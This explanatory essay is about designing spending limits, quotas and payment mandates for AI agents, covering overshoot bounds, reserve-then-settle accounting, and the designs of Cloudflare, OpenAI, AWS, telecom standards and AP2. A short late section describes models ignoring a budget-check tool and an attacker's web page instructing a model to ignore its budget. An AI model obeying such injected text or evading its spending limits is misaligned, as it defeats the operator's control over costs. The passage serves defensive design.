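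Suppose an agent's run can cost up to $2 a minute and has a $10 cap. The system checks spending every 30 seconds and needs up to 15 seconds to stop the run, because it has to end calls in progress. The run can therefore exceed its cap by up to $2 × 0.75 = $1.50, for a total of $11.50. Checking every five seconds lowers the maximum overshoot to about 67 cents. More frequent checks cannot lower it below 50 cents, because the run can still cost that much in the 15 seconds it may take to stop.

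The operator could instead stop the run at $8.50, which keeps the total within $10. But this would also stop a run that would have finished at $9.

The bound assumes that the count is up to date at each test. If usage reports arrive up to a minute late, that minute has to be added to T and D, and the bound in the example rises from $1.50 to $3.50. The system also has to run the test during the use, because updating the count does not by itself stop the use.

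The formula works best for costs that build up steadily, like phone charges. An agent that buys lookups at $6 each may spend nothing for ten minutes and then $6 at once, so an average rate would be misleading. In that case, R × (T + D) has to be replaced by the most the agent can spend in any period of length T + D. If the agent can buy one lookup in that time, the overshoot can reach $6.

Stopping a use halfway can also waste the money already spent on it. If a run needs $11 to finish a task and the system stops it at $10, the user may have paid $10 for nothing, whereas a post-update would have let the run finish for $1 more. This is a good reason to let a use finish if its cost has a known ceiling and the cap is a budgeting target, but not if the run is stuck in a loop, since waiting for it to end could cost any amount.

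### The most a post-update can miss

With a post-update, the system can refuse the next use but cannot stop one that has become too expensive. Suppose it admits a use whenever recorded spending is below the cap. Let k be the largest number of uses that can be in progress at once, and m the most that one of them can cost. Assume for now that the system records each cost as soon as the use ends.

1. When the system admitted the last use, recorded spending was below the cap.
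2. Only the uses then in progress were missing from the record. Including the new one, there were at most k.
3. Each of them costs at most m, and the system admits no more uses after the last one.

overshoot < k × m

For an agent that makes one $6 call at a time, k is 1 and m is $6. With a $10 cap, the system allows the first call when recorded spending is $0 and the second when it is $6, for a total of $12. The overshoot is $2, well within the bound. The overshoot is largest when recorded spending is just below the cap. If it is $9.99, another $6 call brings the total to $15.99.

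Simultaneous uses make the problem worse. Suppose twenty calls, each costing up to 50 cents, arrive together when recorded spending is $9.99. The system allows them all because recorded spending is still below the cap. The total can then reach $19.99, almost twice the cap.

A delay in recording has the same effect as more simultaneous uses, because k must include calls that have ended but are not yet recorded. Suppose an agent makes one call after another, each lasting two seconds, and the system records each cost eight seconds after the call ends. Each call is unrecorded for ten seconds from its start, and a new one starts every two seconds, so up to five are unrecorded at any time. At 50 cents a call, the bound is $2.50, compared with 50 cents if the system recorded each cost as soon as the call ended.

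The bound also depends on what counts as one use. Suppose the cap is $10 and a run makes 200 calls, one after another, at 50 cents each. If the whole run is one use, the system admits it when spending is $0 and records the $100 cost at the end, $90 above the cap. If each call is a separate use and the system records its cost before the next request, the system refuses the twenty-first call because spending has reached $10. Under the same post-update rule, treating each call as a use prevents the overshoot in this example and keeps it below 50 cents in general.

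There is no bound without a limit on k or m. The original membership rule also has no bound, because its test ignores spending.

### Cloudflare's spend limits

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses a post-update in AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from customers' programs to AI model providers. Cloudflare (2026) introduced spend limits for the gateway in June, citing companies that gave their engineers a shared key to AI models and could not explain the monthly bill. A spend limit is a budget in dollars rather than a limit on the number of requests. Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) gives as examples $200 a day for each user and $10,000 a day for the whole gateway.

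The current documentation page, Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, describes how the gateway handles a request:

1. Before it forwards the request, the gateway checks all the limits that apply. If spending is over any of them, it returns an error and by default blocks the request.
2. Otherwise it sends the request to the provider.
3. After the request is complete, the gateway records its cost, which it calculates from the number of tokens and the model's price.

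Cloudflare calls the limits "eventually consistent" and warns that a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed a limit before it is enforced. A request waits for the check in the first step, but not for its own cost to be recorded. On the same page, Cloudflare says the tracking happens "in real time". That can be true only of requests whose cost the gateway has already recorded, because a request in progress has not yet added to the total.

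Cloudflare does not give a figure for the possible excess, but it can be calculated from the bound for post-updates. Suppose a request costs at most 40 cents, and one user's agents can have up to 50 requests running or not yet recorded by the gateway. That user would exceed the $200 limit by less than $20. If the whole gateway can have up to 1,000 such requests, the excess over the $10,000 limit stays below $400, or 4 percent. Most companies could probably accept that in a daily budget. An agent working alone with a $10 limit and 100 simultaneous requests could overspend by almost $40, nearly four times its limit. Allowing it only five requests at a time would reduce the bound to $2.

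To use the bound, a customer has to know the most that a single request can cost. Cloudflare advises customers to start with a high limit and observe their usage before enforcing a lower one. This shows them what their requests typically cost, but a later request may cost more than any they have seen.

Cloudflare describes its recorded cost as a best-effort estimate and refers customers to the provider for the exact bill. If the estimates were 5 percent too low, real spending would be about $10,526 when the record showed $10,000. Unlike the excess from a burst, this error remains after the record catches up. The limits also cover only models whose prices Cloudflare knows.

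To keep work from stopping at the limit, a customer can have the gateway switch to a cheaper model once the main model's budget runs out. The agent can then continue its task, but it also keeps spending money. To cap total spending, the customer has to add a limit across all models, which the gateway enforces with the same delay.

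## Reserving the maximum and settling afterwards

Cloudflare's limits can overshoot because the recorded total leaves out requests in progress. To include them, a system can record each request's maximum possible cost before it starts, then replace that figure with the actual cost when it ends. The amount recorded in advance is called a reservation, and replacing it with the actual cost is called settlement.

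The agent with $10 makes calls that usually cost five cents but can cost up to $4. When the system deducted $4 each time and refunded nothing, it refused the third call. If it returns the unused $3.95 after each five-cent call, the agent can make 121 calls, for $6.05, before its balance falls below $4. The remaining $3.95 would cover 79 more calls at the usual price, but the system cannot allow another call because it might cost $4.

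### Two updates and an invariant

In UCON, this is a pre-update followed by a post-update. Let C be the cap, s the recorded spending and r the total reserved for uses in progress. For a use that can cost at most m:

- Test: the system allows the use only if s + r + m ≤ C.
- Pre-update: it then replaces r with r + m.
- Post-update: when the use ends at an actual cost of a, it replaces r with r − m and s with s + a.

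Park and Sandhu use the same two updates in their example of an object that ten people may use at once. A session in this example uses nothing up, so the whole reserved place becomes free again when the session ends.

The rule has an invariant, a statement that remains true after every step: s + r ≤ C.

1. At the start, s and r are both zero.
2. A reservation raises s + r by m, and the test allows it only if the new sum is at most C.
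3. A settlement changes s + r by a − m. If the use cost no more than its reservation, the sum stays the same or falls.

The invariant also covers money that the agent has spent but the system has not yet recorded. A call in progress cannot have cost more than its reservation, so real spending never exceeds s + r, and therefore never exceeds the cap. Under the post-update rule, twenty simultaneous calls of up to 50 cents each could take recorded spending from $9.99 to $19.99. With reservations, the system refuses all twenty. If they arrive when recorded spending is $5, it allows ten and refuses the rest. If those ten cost only five cents each, recorded spending rises to $5.50 and the system can allow nine more.

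The cap is guaranteed only if a ≤ m. If a call costs more than its reservation, settlement raises s + r by the excess. The next admission test includes that excess, so only calls already in progress at the last admission can push the total past the cap. The overshoot is at most the sum of their excesses. A designer can choose to accept this risk and reserve less than the maximum. With a 50-cent reservation for calls that can cost $4, the system refuses fewer calls, but each call in progress can add as much as $3.50 to the overshoot.

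Like the test and the pre-update, settlement has to be atomic. Suppose the cap is $10 and a $6 call has just ended. If the system removes the reservation before it records the cost, a request that arrives in between is checked against the full $10. A system that can't do both at once should record the cost first, which at worst causes a false refusal.

A missing settlement is also less dangerous than a missing post-update in a system that only charges afterwards. Without the settlement, the maximum stays reserved and the agent has less to spend than it should, whereas a missing post-update makes the use free.

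### OpenAI's two-cent budget

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) applies this rule to a single run of an agent. Programs use the Responses API to call OpenAI's models. OpenAI offers spending limits for organizations and projects, but those don't show whether one task has enough budget left for its next request. In the example, a customer asks when an order will arrive, and the application gives the support ticket a budget of $0.02. OpenAI made up the prices and token counts.

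Output tokens, which the model writes, cost $20 per million. Input tokens, which it reads, cost $4 per million, or $2 if the provider has them stored from an earlier request (cached input). If the provider stores them for later (a cache write), they cost $8. The application limits each reply to 250 output tokens. The first reply goes as follows:

1. The controller checks that the budget can pay for 250 output tokens, which cost $0.005. If it can't, there is no point in counting the input.
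2. It asks the API to count the input, which comes to 1,200 tokens.
3. It doesn't know how the provider will bill those tokens, so it prices them all as cache writes and assumes a reply of full length: (1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146.
4. This fits within $0.02, so the controller reserves $0.0146 and sends the request.
5. The response reports 300 ordinary input tokens, 400 cached ones, 500 cache writes and 200 output tokens: (300 × $4 + 400 × $2 + 500 × $8 + 200 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.01.
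6. The controller removes the reservation and records $0.01 as spent.

The application then asks for a second version of the reply. The input is again 1,200 tokens, so the controller would have to reserve another $0.0146. That would bring the total to $0.0246, including the $0.01 already spent, so the controller refuses the request without sending it.

A second reply at the same cost as the first would have brought the total to exactly $0.02, which the test allows, so the refusal may have been unnecessary. But the controller could not determine the reply's cost in advance, and a reply at the maximum cost would have exceeded the budget by 23 percent.

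The difference between the reserved and the actual cost of the first reply came mostly from the input:

| Part of the request | Reserved | Actual cost | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, 1,200 tokens | $0.0096 | $0.0060 | $0.0036 |
| Output, 250 tokens reserved and 200 used | $0.0050 | $0.0040 | $0.0010 |
| Total | $0.0146 | $0.0100 | $0.0046 |

Knowing that the input would again cost $0.006 would not have been enough to allow the second reply, because the controller would still have had to reserve $0.011 with only $0.01 left. The application could also lower the output limit, but with $0.0096 reserved for the input, the remaining $0.0004 would buy only 20 output tokens.

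The controller reserved about one and a half times the cost of the first reply, much less than the four to six times that Khan reports for a simple estimator.

The code protects the invariant in several ways. It stores amounts as exact fractions, so rounding can't push a total of exactly $0.02 over the limit. A lock makes each reservation and each settlement atomic within one Python process, though workers on several servers would need a shared record. The code also won't run unless the programmer has switched off automatic retries, since a retry could add a second charge under the same reservation. If a reply costs more than its reservation, the controller records the full cost and blocks the rest of the run. If it can't confirm the cost, it blocks the run and leaves the reservation in place.

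### What the two cents do not cover

OpenAI's controller limits only the cost of model tokens, for ordinary requests that return their answer in one piece. OpenAI lists these exclusions:

- Hosted tools and storage. A web search, for example, can incur a fee per call as well as charges for related tokens.
- Special prices, including those for other processing tiers, particular regions, very long inputs and individual accounts.
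- Streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece, and background requests, which can return a status such as "queued" before the work is done.
- Agent runs that OpenAI's own servers manage.

A run can therefore cost more than $0.02 even if the controller works correctly. If the agent made three web searches at an assumed fee of one cent each, the ticket would cost up to five cents, and the controller would still show at most two. The application could fix this by reserving the search fee from the same budget before each search. Special prices are harder to handle, because a reservation that uses the wrong price may be too low. For streamed and background requests, the application needs another way to learn the final usage before it can settle.

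The list does not include reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working towards its answer. According to OpenAI, the reported output total already includes them, so the controller must not count them again. If that total exceeds the output limit, the controller blocks the run.

### Holds on a payment card

Payment cards have long worked in a similar way. When a guest checks in, the hotel reserves an amount that should cover the stay by asking the card issuer to authorize it. The issuer lowers the guest's available credit but doesn't charge her yet. At checkout, the hotel settles by capturing the final bill, and the issuer releases the rest. Card payments are less strict about the condition a ≤ m, since a diner may add a tip after a restaurant has authorized the bill.

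The x402 protocol for agent payments has a scheme called "upto", in which the buyer authorizes a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. In an example from Base, a blockchain network, the buyer authorizes $0.10, uses $0.04 worth of the service and pays $0.04.

As with x402's vouchers, the seller can be sure of collecting only if someone also sets the money aside. The x402 documentation now also describes "auth-capture", which sets the buyer's money aside in escrow. After the service, the seller can capture the money, or the buyer can get it back through a cancellation or refund.

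### Prepaid phone calls in small grants

A hotel can estimate the cost of a stay, but a phone company doesn't know how long a caller will talk. Her call can cost up to the whole balance on her card. If the company reserved all of it, she could not send a paid message during the call.

*Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019) describes how telecom operators avoid this. Network equipment uses the Diameter protocol to check with an operator's servers who a user is and what she may use. The document, internet standard RFC 8506, replaces RFC 4006 and defines credit control as checking for credit, reserving it, deducting what the user consumed and refunding the rest.

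In the standard, the client is the equipment that provides the service, and the credit-control server is the computer that manages the account. Suppose the card holds $10, a call costs $0.10 a minute, the server grants ten minutes at a time, and the caller talks for 34 minutes.

1. Before connecting the call, the client sends an initial request. The server works out the price, reserves $1 and grants ten minutes.
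2. The client connects the call and counts the minutes.
3. After ten minutes, the client reports them as used and asks for more. The server deducts $1, reserves another $1 and grants ten more minutes. The same happens after 20 and 30 minutes.
4. When the caller hangs up, the client reports the last four minutes. The server deducts $0.40 and returns $0.60 to the balance.

The caller has paid $3.40, and the server never reserved more than $1 at a time. The server can grant units of data or money instead of minutes. A grant may have a time limit, after which the client has to report the caller's usage even if units remain.

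When the balance covers only one more grant, the server can mark that grant as final and specify whether the client should end the service, restrict it or redirect the user when the grant runs out. In one of the standard's examples, the equipment puts the other party on hold and connects the caller to a machine that takes her credit card number. Once she has topped up her account, the equipment reconnects the two parties.

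Prices that change during a session require a more cautious grant. If data costs $1 per megabyte now and $2 after six o'clock, a $10 reservation should cover only five megabytes, since the customer might use them all after six. But if she uses them all before six, half of the reservation was unnecessary. Bertz and colleagues recommend issuing two grants, one for each price, that draw on the same pool of credit. The pool is empty when

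C₁ × M₁ + C₂ × M₂ ≥ S

Here C₁ and C₂ are the amounts she has used at each price, M₁ and M₂ are weights that reflect the prices, and S is the total credit in the pool. With S = 10 and weights of 1 and 2, she can use ten megabytes before six, five after six, or a mixture such as four before and three after. The same formula lets different services share one pool, so an operator doesn't have to make a separate small reservation for each.

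The server has to keep a record of every open session to settle it. For services that are sure to succeed, the standard therefore also offers direct debiting, an ordinary pre-update in which the server deducts the price at once and keeps no session. Direct debiting also suits services with a long wait between request and delivery, which would otherwise keep a session open throughout. In the standard's example of a picture message, the operator charges the sender once its server has stored the message, and refunds her if the transfer to the recipient fails.

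### The price of smaller grants

Each grant takes one request and one answer, and a final exchange settles the last grant. A call with n grants therefore needs 2 × (n + 1) messages. For the 34-minute call, the choice of grant size has the following effect:

| Minutes per grant | Most reserved at once | Grants | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10.00 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | $1.00 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | $0.10 | 34 | 70 |

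Granting one minute at a time amounts to an ongoing update, with a new test and deduction every minute. Unlike in the usual ongoing update, the server reserves each minute before the caller uses it. There is no overshoot if the client stops the call when its units run out.

In practice, a short period of use can go unreserved. The client should ask for more units well before the old ones run out, so that the call doesn't pause while it waits for an answer. But once the client has reported its use, it has no units until the answer arrives. A new grant applies from the point where the reported count stopped. If the server refuses, no reservation covers the use during the wait. If the answer takes half a second, that use costs less than a tenth of a cent for a call at $0.10 a minute, and about 1.7 cents for an agent's run at $2 a minute.

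OpenAI's controller also works with small grants if the whole run counts as the use. It reserves money for one model call at a time, so a long run does not tie up its full maximum cost from the start, but it may run out of money before it finishes. Suppose two runs share a balance of $10 and each needs $6. If the system reserves the full $6 before starting a run, one run finishes and the other has to wait. If it reserves money call by call, both can start, spend $5 each and stop with neither task complete. Reserving for the whole run is therefore better when only the finished task has value, while small grants are better for uses such as phone calls, where a partial result is useful.

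An application cannot cheaply divide a single model call in the same way. It could limit each reply to 50 output tokens and then ask the model to continue, but it would have to resend the input every time. At OpenAI's sample prices, resending 1,200 input tokens costs $0.0024 even if they are all cached, which is more than twice the $0.001 cost of the 50 output tokens covered by each extra grant.

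The provider can avoid this expense by counting tokens while the model is still writing. Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud company AWS that gives customers access to AI models, does this for its limits on tokens per minute and per day. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, the service deducts the input tokens and the maximum output when a request starts, adjusts the deduction periodically during processing, and returns the unused tokens at the end. One request thus involves all three of UCON's update times. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a second way of reaching models on Bedrock, with separate limits for input and output. There, the service also stops the model mid-reply if it reaches the output limit.

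The first of these Bedrock rules does not always satisfy the condition a ≤ m. AWS multiplies output tokens by a "burndown rate" in the final count, but not in the formula for the initial deduction. If the rate were 5, a request with 1,000 input tokens and a maximum of 1,000 output tokens would reserve 2,000 tokens and could use up 6,000. The periodic adjustments reduce the problem for later requests, and a limit on tokens per minute soon recovers from an overshoot. A dollar budget does not recover, so its controller would have to multiply the maximum output by the same rate before reserving.

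## Agent spending limits, call budgets and quotas as update rules

So far, the agent with $10 has had one limit at a time, but real agents often have several. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day. The cycle budget catches a single runaway loop, the task budget covers all the work behind one request, and the daily budget catches usage that stays high for hours.

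To turn a limit into an update rule, a designer must decide whom it limits, which value changes, what counts as one use, and when the value changes and refills. The table lists these choices for five common limits, with made-up numbers.

| Limit | Subject | Attribute | Unit of use | Update time | Refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 per task | The run that carries out the task | Money spent and money reserved | One paid call | Reserve before, settle after | None |
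| 1,000 API calls a day | The user, across all her agents | Calls left today | One request sent, including retries | Before | At midnight |
| Token quota of 100,000 an hour | The team's account | Tokens available | One model call | Reserve before, settle after | At a steady rate |
| 100 e-mails an hour | The user's mailbox | Times of recent e-mails | One recipient | Before | An hour after each e-mail |
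| One human approval | The run named in the approval | Status of the approval | The exact action approved | Reserve before, settle after | None |

The system has to reserve part of the dollar cap and the token quota before a model call because it doesn't know how much the call will use until it ends. A request or an e-mail always counts as one, so the system can subtract it in advance. An approval also counts as one, but the system needs a second update to record what happened to the approved action.

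### Two of the rules in full

For the daily call budget, let N be the allowance of 1,000 calls, n the number of calls left and d the date of the last refill. When a request arrives, the system carries out these steps as one atomic operation:

1. Refill: if today's date is later than d, it sets n to N and d to today's date.
2. Test: it allows the call only if n ≥ 1.
3. Pre-update: if it allows the call, it replaces n with n − 1.

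The refill has to come before the test. If the system refilled only after allowing a call, an agent that used its last call on Monday would fail the test on Tuesday and every day after. The system also has to refill only when the date is later than d. If it refilled whenever the date differed from d, two servers whose clocks were on either side of midnight could keep refilling the same budget.

In UCON, a mutable attribute changes because of a use, so the rule calculates a time-based refill when the next request arrives rather than at midnight.

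Suppose a person gives an agent approval to transfer $500 to a particular account within ten minutes. Let q be the status of that approval, which starts as *unused*.

- Test: the system allows the transfer only if it matches the approved one in every detail, the ten minutes have not passed, and q is *unused*.
- Pre-update: it changes q to *reserved*.
- Post-update: if the transfer went through or its outcome is unclear, the system changes q to *spent*. If it can establish that the transfer never started, it may change q back to *unused*.

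*Agent libOS* follows similar steps when a person gives an agent one-time permission to send sensitive data to an outside recipient. It ties the permission to one process, one recipient, a deadline and a digest of the data (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes). The agent can't pass the permission on. If the person approved only "a transfer", the agent could change the amount afterward.

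### Windows and buckets

The simplest way to refill an allowance is to restore it in full at the start of each fixed window, such as an hour or a day. If an agent may send 100 e-mails an hour and the count resets on the hour, it can send 100 at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00. Most people would read the limit as allowing no more than 100 e-mails in those two minutes, but the agent can send 200.

A rolling window prevents this by counting the e-mails sent in the past 60 minutes. The system stores the time of each e-mail and allows another only if that count is below 100. The agent that sent 100 at 10:59 has to wait until 11:59. A rolling window needs more storage because the system has to keep up to 100 timestamps rather than one number.

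The token-bucket algorithm needs only a level and the time of its last update. The bucket's "tokens" are units of allowance, which may stand for tokens of text, e-mails or cents. Let B be the bucket's capacity, r its refill rate, b its level and t the time since the last update:

- Refill: the system replaces b with the smaller of B and b + r × t.
- Test: it allows a use that costs m only if b ≥ m.
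- Pre-update: it then replaces b with b − m.

If an agent's bucket holds at most B and refills at rate r, the agent can spend at most B + r × t in any period of length t. It starts the period with no more than B, and refills add no more than r × t. A bucket that holds 100 and refills at 100 an hour limits a burst to about 100, but it allows 200 over an hour if it starts full. To keep every hour at or below 100, the capacity and the hourly refill must add up to no more than 100.

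| Refill for an e-mail limit | Most in two minutes | Most in any hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 100 an hour | 200 | 200 |
| Rolling window, 100 an hour | 100 | 100 |
| Bucket holding 100, refilled at 100 an hour | 103 | 200 |
| Bucket holding 20, refilled at 80 an hour | 22 | 100 |

Arcjet's *How to Enforce Token and Spend Budgets on AI Agents*, a guide from a software security vendor, uses a bucket that holds 5,000 units and refills at 2,000 an hour. One user's agents could spend up to 7,000 units in the first hour and 53,000 in the first day. The system deducts an estimate before each call, and the sample code never corrects it afterwards. If the estimates were half the real usage, the agents could use twice those amounts.

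A bucket refills, so it slows a stuck agent but never stops it for good. An agent in a loop would go on using 2,000 units an hour all night. AWS therefore recommends slowing an agent down when its usage stays high, and cutting it off when usage in a single session runs out of control. The cutoff needs a cap that does not refill, such as the $10 limit for a task.

Refills can also interfere with reservations. Suppose an agent has $10 a day, and the system reserves $4 for a call just before midnight. At midnight, the system resets the balance to $10. The call then costs only five cents, so the system returns $3.95, which gives the agent $13.95 for the new day. The system can avoid this by settling each reservation against the budget period in which it was made. Dakota, a payments company, has a related rule that counts scheduled payments against the month in which they fall due.

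An administrator who changes an agent's spending limit can accidentally reset the count of what it has spent. Under Dakota's earlier design, a customer who wanted to raise an agent's monthly limit had to cancel its mandate, the record of what it may spend, and create a new one with the count at zero. An agent that had already spent $9,000 of $10,000 could get a new limit of $20,000 and spend $29,000 in total that month. Dakota now lets customers change the limit without resetting the count, so that agent would have $11,000 left.

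### Splitting a budget or sharing it

A parent agent often hands parts of a task to sub-agents. If every new sub-agent received its own $10, the parent could raise its spending power to $100 by creating ten of them. The sub-agents therefore have to spend the parent's money, from either separate shares or a common balance.

Suppose a parent agent splits its $10 budget equally among five sub-agents. Four of them finish after spending $1 each, but the fifth needs $3. The whole job would cost $7, yet the system refuses the fifth sub-agent once it has spent its $2, even though the other four have $4 left between them. The parent can recover that money if sub-agents return what they haven't spent, but only once they have finished, so a sub-agent that runs out early may have to wait.

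With a common balance, all five would finish. However, a single sub-agent stuck in a loop could spend the whole $10 and leave nothing for the others. The system also has to process charges to a common balance one at a time, so the sub-agents compete for access to it. In Khan's Rust package, a sub-agent that owns its share can spend from it without a lock, but the extension for shared pools uses a lock to prevent races.

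Splitting the budget suits sub-agents with predictable costs, and it stops one faulty sub-agent from spending the others' money. Sharing one budget works better when nobody can tell which part of the job will be expensive. A parent agent can also give out small shares and top them up on request, as phone companies do with minutes.

Hierarchical accounting combines a shared balance with a separate cap for each sub-agent. In *Agent libOS*, the system applies each charge to the process that incurred it, its parent, the parent's parent and so on up to the top. Adapted to the notation for reservations, a use that can cost m has to pass this test for every process x in that chain:

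sₓ + rₓ + m ≤ Cₓ

Here sₓ is what x and its descendants have spent, rₓ is what they have reserved, and Cₓ is the cap for x. If any test fails, the system refuses the use and changes no records. Otherwise it adds m to every rₓ.

Suppose a coordinator has a cap of $10 and its two sub-agents, a researcher and a writer, have caps of $6 each:

1. The researcher spends $5. The system records $5 for the researcher and $5 for the coordinator.
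2. The writer asks for a $6 call. This fits its own cap, but it would bring the coordinator's total to $11, so the system refuses.
3. The writer asks for a $4 call instead. The system allows it and records $4 for the writer and $9 for the coordinator.

The sub-agents' $6 caps add up to $12, which is safe because every charge also counts against the coordinator's $10 cap. Either sub-agent can spend more than half the $10, up to $6, if the other needs less. But every charge in the tree still has to update the coordinator's record, so agents still compete for access to it.

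Copying an agent raises the same problem as creating one. *Agent libOS* can save a process and later start a copy from the saved state. If the copy kept the original's balance and approvals, saving an agent before it spent anything and then starting a copy would double its allowance. The system therefore reserves the copy's budget from its current parent and removes any permissions with a limited number of uses.

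### Where the translation strains

Every rule in the table depends on what the system counts as one use. An agent with one e-mail left can write to a mailing list of 5,000 people if the system counts messages, but not if it counts recipients. A limit on requests to an application may count only the start of a job, although Arcjet points out that one request can lead to 50 tool calls. *Agent libOS* counts a model call and its retries as one logical call, and warns that such counts do not represent physical requests or money.

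The number of calls is a poor guide to the number of tokens. AWS notes that an agent incurs the cost of its whole context, the text the model reads, each time it calls the model. Suppose each call adds 1,000 tokens to the context and resends all the earlier ones. Ten calls then use 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000 input tokens, while 100 calls use 5.05 million, about 92 times as many. AWS recommends limiting tool calls and the growth of an agent's memory as well as cost.

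A dollar cap also does little to limit harm. An agent can delete a customer database for a fraction of a cent in tokens, so a $10 budget could allow thousands of such deletions. A quota on deletions limits harm more directly, but it counts a temporary file the same as the only copy of a contract. In *Why Agents SDK needs a before tool call hook*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor argues for checks based on the class of action rather than its cost, with special treatment for irreversible actions. Routine actions could then draw on a shared quota, while each irreversible action would use up its own approval.

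Restoring the budget or quota an agent used for an action doesn't undo the action. If an agent sends an e-mail to the wrong person, restoring its quota lets it send another e-mail but doesn't retrieve the first.

Stopping an agent at its limit partway through a task can cause harm. Arcjet suggests that a research agent at its limit can often return partial results, while a payment workflow must stop because a half-completed sequence is worse than a refused one. But stopping after the third of five payments leaves the sequence half complete. Reserving the money and any approvals for all five payments before the first one avoids this.

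### Keeping the count out of the model's reach

Participants in the same forum thread recommend checking the budget in ordinary code around each expensive tool, with a hard limit outside the agent as well. They advise against giving the agent a "check my budget" tool and instructing the model to use it before spending money, because the model might not call the tool or might ignore the result. If the agent is stuck in a loop, the budget check becomes another call in the loop.

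AWS similarly recommends enforcing limits outside the agent's control loop, the cycle in which the model chooses its next action. In AWS's design, tool calls pass through a gateway that applies the operator's policies. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page that lead the model to ignore its budget, but the gateway still refuses calls over the limit because it checks them independently of the model. This protects the limit only if the agent cannot reach the tool another way or change the stored total.

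The label under which the system stores the total needs the same protection. Arcjet warns against taking the label from a request header or from an argument that the model supplies. If an agent could give a new user name with each call, it would get a full quota every time.

AWS also asks for checks before each call instead of alerts afterwards. This determines when to decide whether a call may proceed, but not when to update the total, so spending can still exceed the limit if the total omits requests in progress, as Cloudflare's does. The operator must also decide what happens when the counter is unavailable. Arcjet's direct check lets the call proceed in that case unless the developer adds a line of code to block it.

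### Mandates for agent payments

When an agent buys from an outside seller, the payment may bypass the operator's own gateway. Several payment systems therefore attach limits to the agent's permission to pay. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard, in 2025. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, its development now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

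AP2 calls a signed permission a mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the following sequence for a purchase that an agent makes while its user is away:

1. The user approves an open mandate, which sets conditions such as permitted sellers, a price range or a total budget.
2. The agent chooses a purchase and signs a closed mandate for the exact amount.
3. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks the closed mandate against the conditions. The card network may check it too.
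4. If every condition holds, the agent receives the credential it needs to pay.

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The budget condition in AP2's *Payment Mandate* is close to a pre-update. The new amount plus all earlier ones must not exceed the maximum, and the verifier must add the new amount to the total after approving it. The price is already fixed, so there is no need to reserve money for an unknown cost. But the specification does not require the check and the addition to be atomic, and the budget rule has no step for subtracting a payment that later fails.

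Two details in AP2 could lead implementations to enforce different limits. AP2 expresses payment amounts in cents but gives no unit for the budget, for which its example value is 1000.00. A verifier that read a budget of 100,000 cents as dollars would allow $100,000 instead of $1,000. AP2 also permits repeated payments as long as the maximum number is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences". If the current occurrences exclude the payment under review, a limit of 12 allows a thirteenth payment.

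AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. The rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several purchases under one mandate, but read literally, it would also block the repeated payments that AP2 permits elsewhere. It also relies on the agent to comply, although AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. To enforce the limit, the verifier must record which mandates it has accepted.

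The Agentic Commerce Protocol, documented by OpenAI and Stripe, has a narrower permission. The protocol's *Delegate payment* gives an example that allows one purchase of up to $100, from one seller, in one checkout session and before a set time. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the resulting payment credential as single-use. If the agent spends $60, it cannot use the other $40 for a second purchase.

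Stripe, a payment processor, gives the seller a credential with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* has a $10 limit, lasts 24 hours and includes a counter of the money captured so far. Stripe deactivates a credential when it reaches its limit or expires, when the issuer revokes it, or when the seller marks it as resolved. A $6 payment under the $10 limit could therefore leave $4 for later, as with an ordinary balance.

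The two limits apply at different moments. According to Stripe's *Class GrantedToken.UsageLimits*, the seller can't confirm a payment after the expiry time, while the maximum restricts how much the seller can capture. On these definitions, a seller could confirm a payment just before the deadline and capture the money after it. Stripe's Ruby library also lists an interval at which the amount limit resets, so the limit can be either a single balance or one that refills.

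The card networks have similar schemes. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the agent's action in one record. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, lists the scheme's payment conditions as permitted payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence. According to Legal Context Protocol, a related project, the user's authorization lasts about 15 minutes if she confirms the purchase herself and between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent acts alone. Visa requires purchase instructions that the consumer has approved. In Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a vendor's guide to using Visa cards with agents, each instruction has a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry.

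A verifier can check a price range or an expiry time by examining one request, but checking a total budget requires a record of all earlier payments. FARIGATE, a product that checks AP2 mandates, records budget and recurrence conditions as evidence but does not yet enforce them; enforcement is planned for later. If nobody else kept the total, an agent with a $1,000 budget and a $300 limit per purchase could make five $300 purchases, each of which would pass, and spend $1,500. AP2 is still at an early stage. In July 2026, Lumar, a company that assesses websites' readiness for agents, listed pilots but no verified production use by a third party.

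## Whether the cost of an action can be known in advance

A system that charges before the use needs a price fixed in advance, as in a payment through AP2. A system that reserves first needs at least a reliable upper bound, and one that charges afterwards needs neither. Much of the disagreement about update times therefore comes from people who have different costs in mind:

- With a fixed price, such as $6 for a lookup, the system can subtract the exact cost in advance.
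- With a bounded price, the system doesn't know the cost but can calculate a maximum, as OpenAI's controller does by counting the input and limiting the output.
- With an open price, the system has no maximum to reserve. A model may bill for reasoning that it never shows, or a tool may buy services from other companies while it works.

Whether work has a maximum cost can depend on what counts as one use. Each call an agent makes may have a maximum price, but the whole run has none because the agent decides how many calls to make. An operator could limit the run to $10 by allowing at most 100 calls of at most 10 cents each. But if the agent usually makes 20 calls at two cents each, the system would have to reserve 25 times the usual cost.

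### Three ways to estimate a model call

The output limit bounds the cost of the reply. The cost of the input is harder to bound because the agent's software has the input as text, but the provider bills by the token. Khan compares three estimators.

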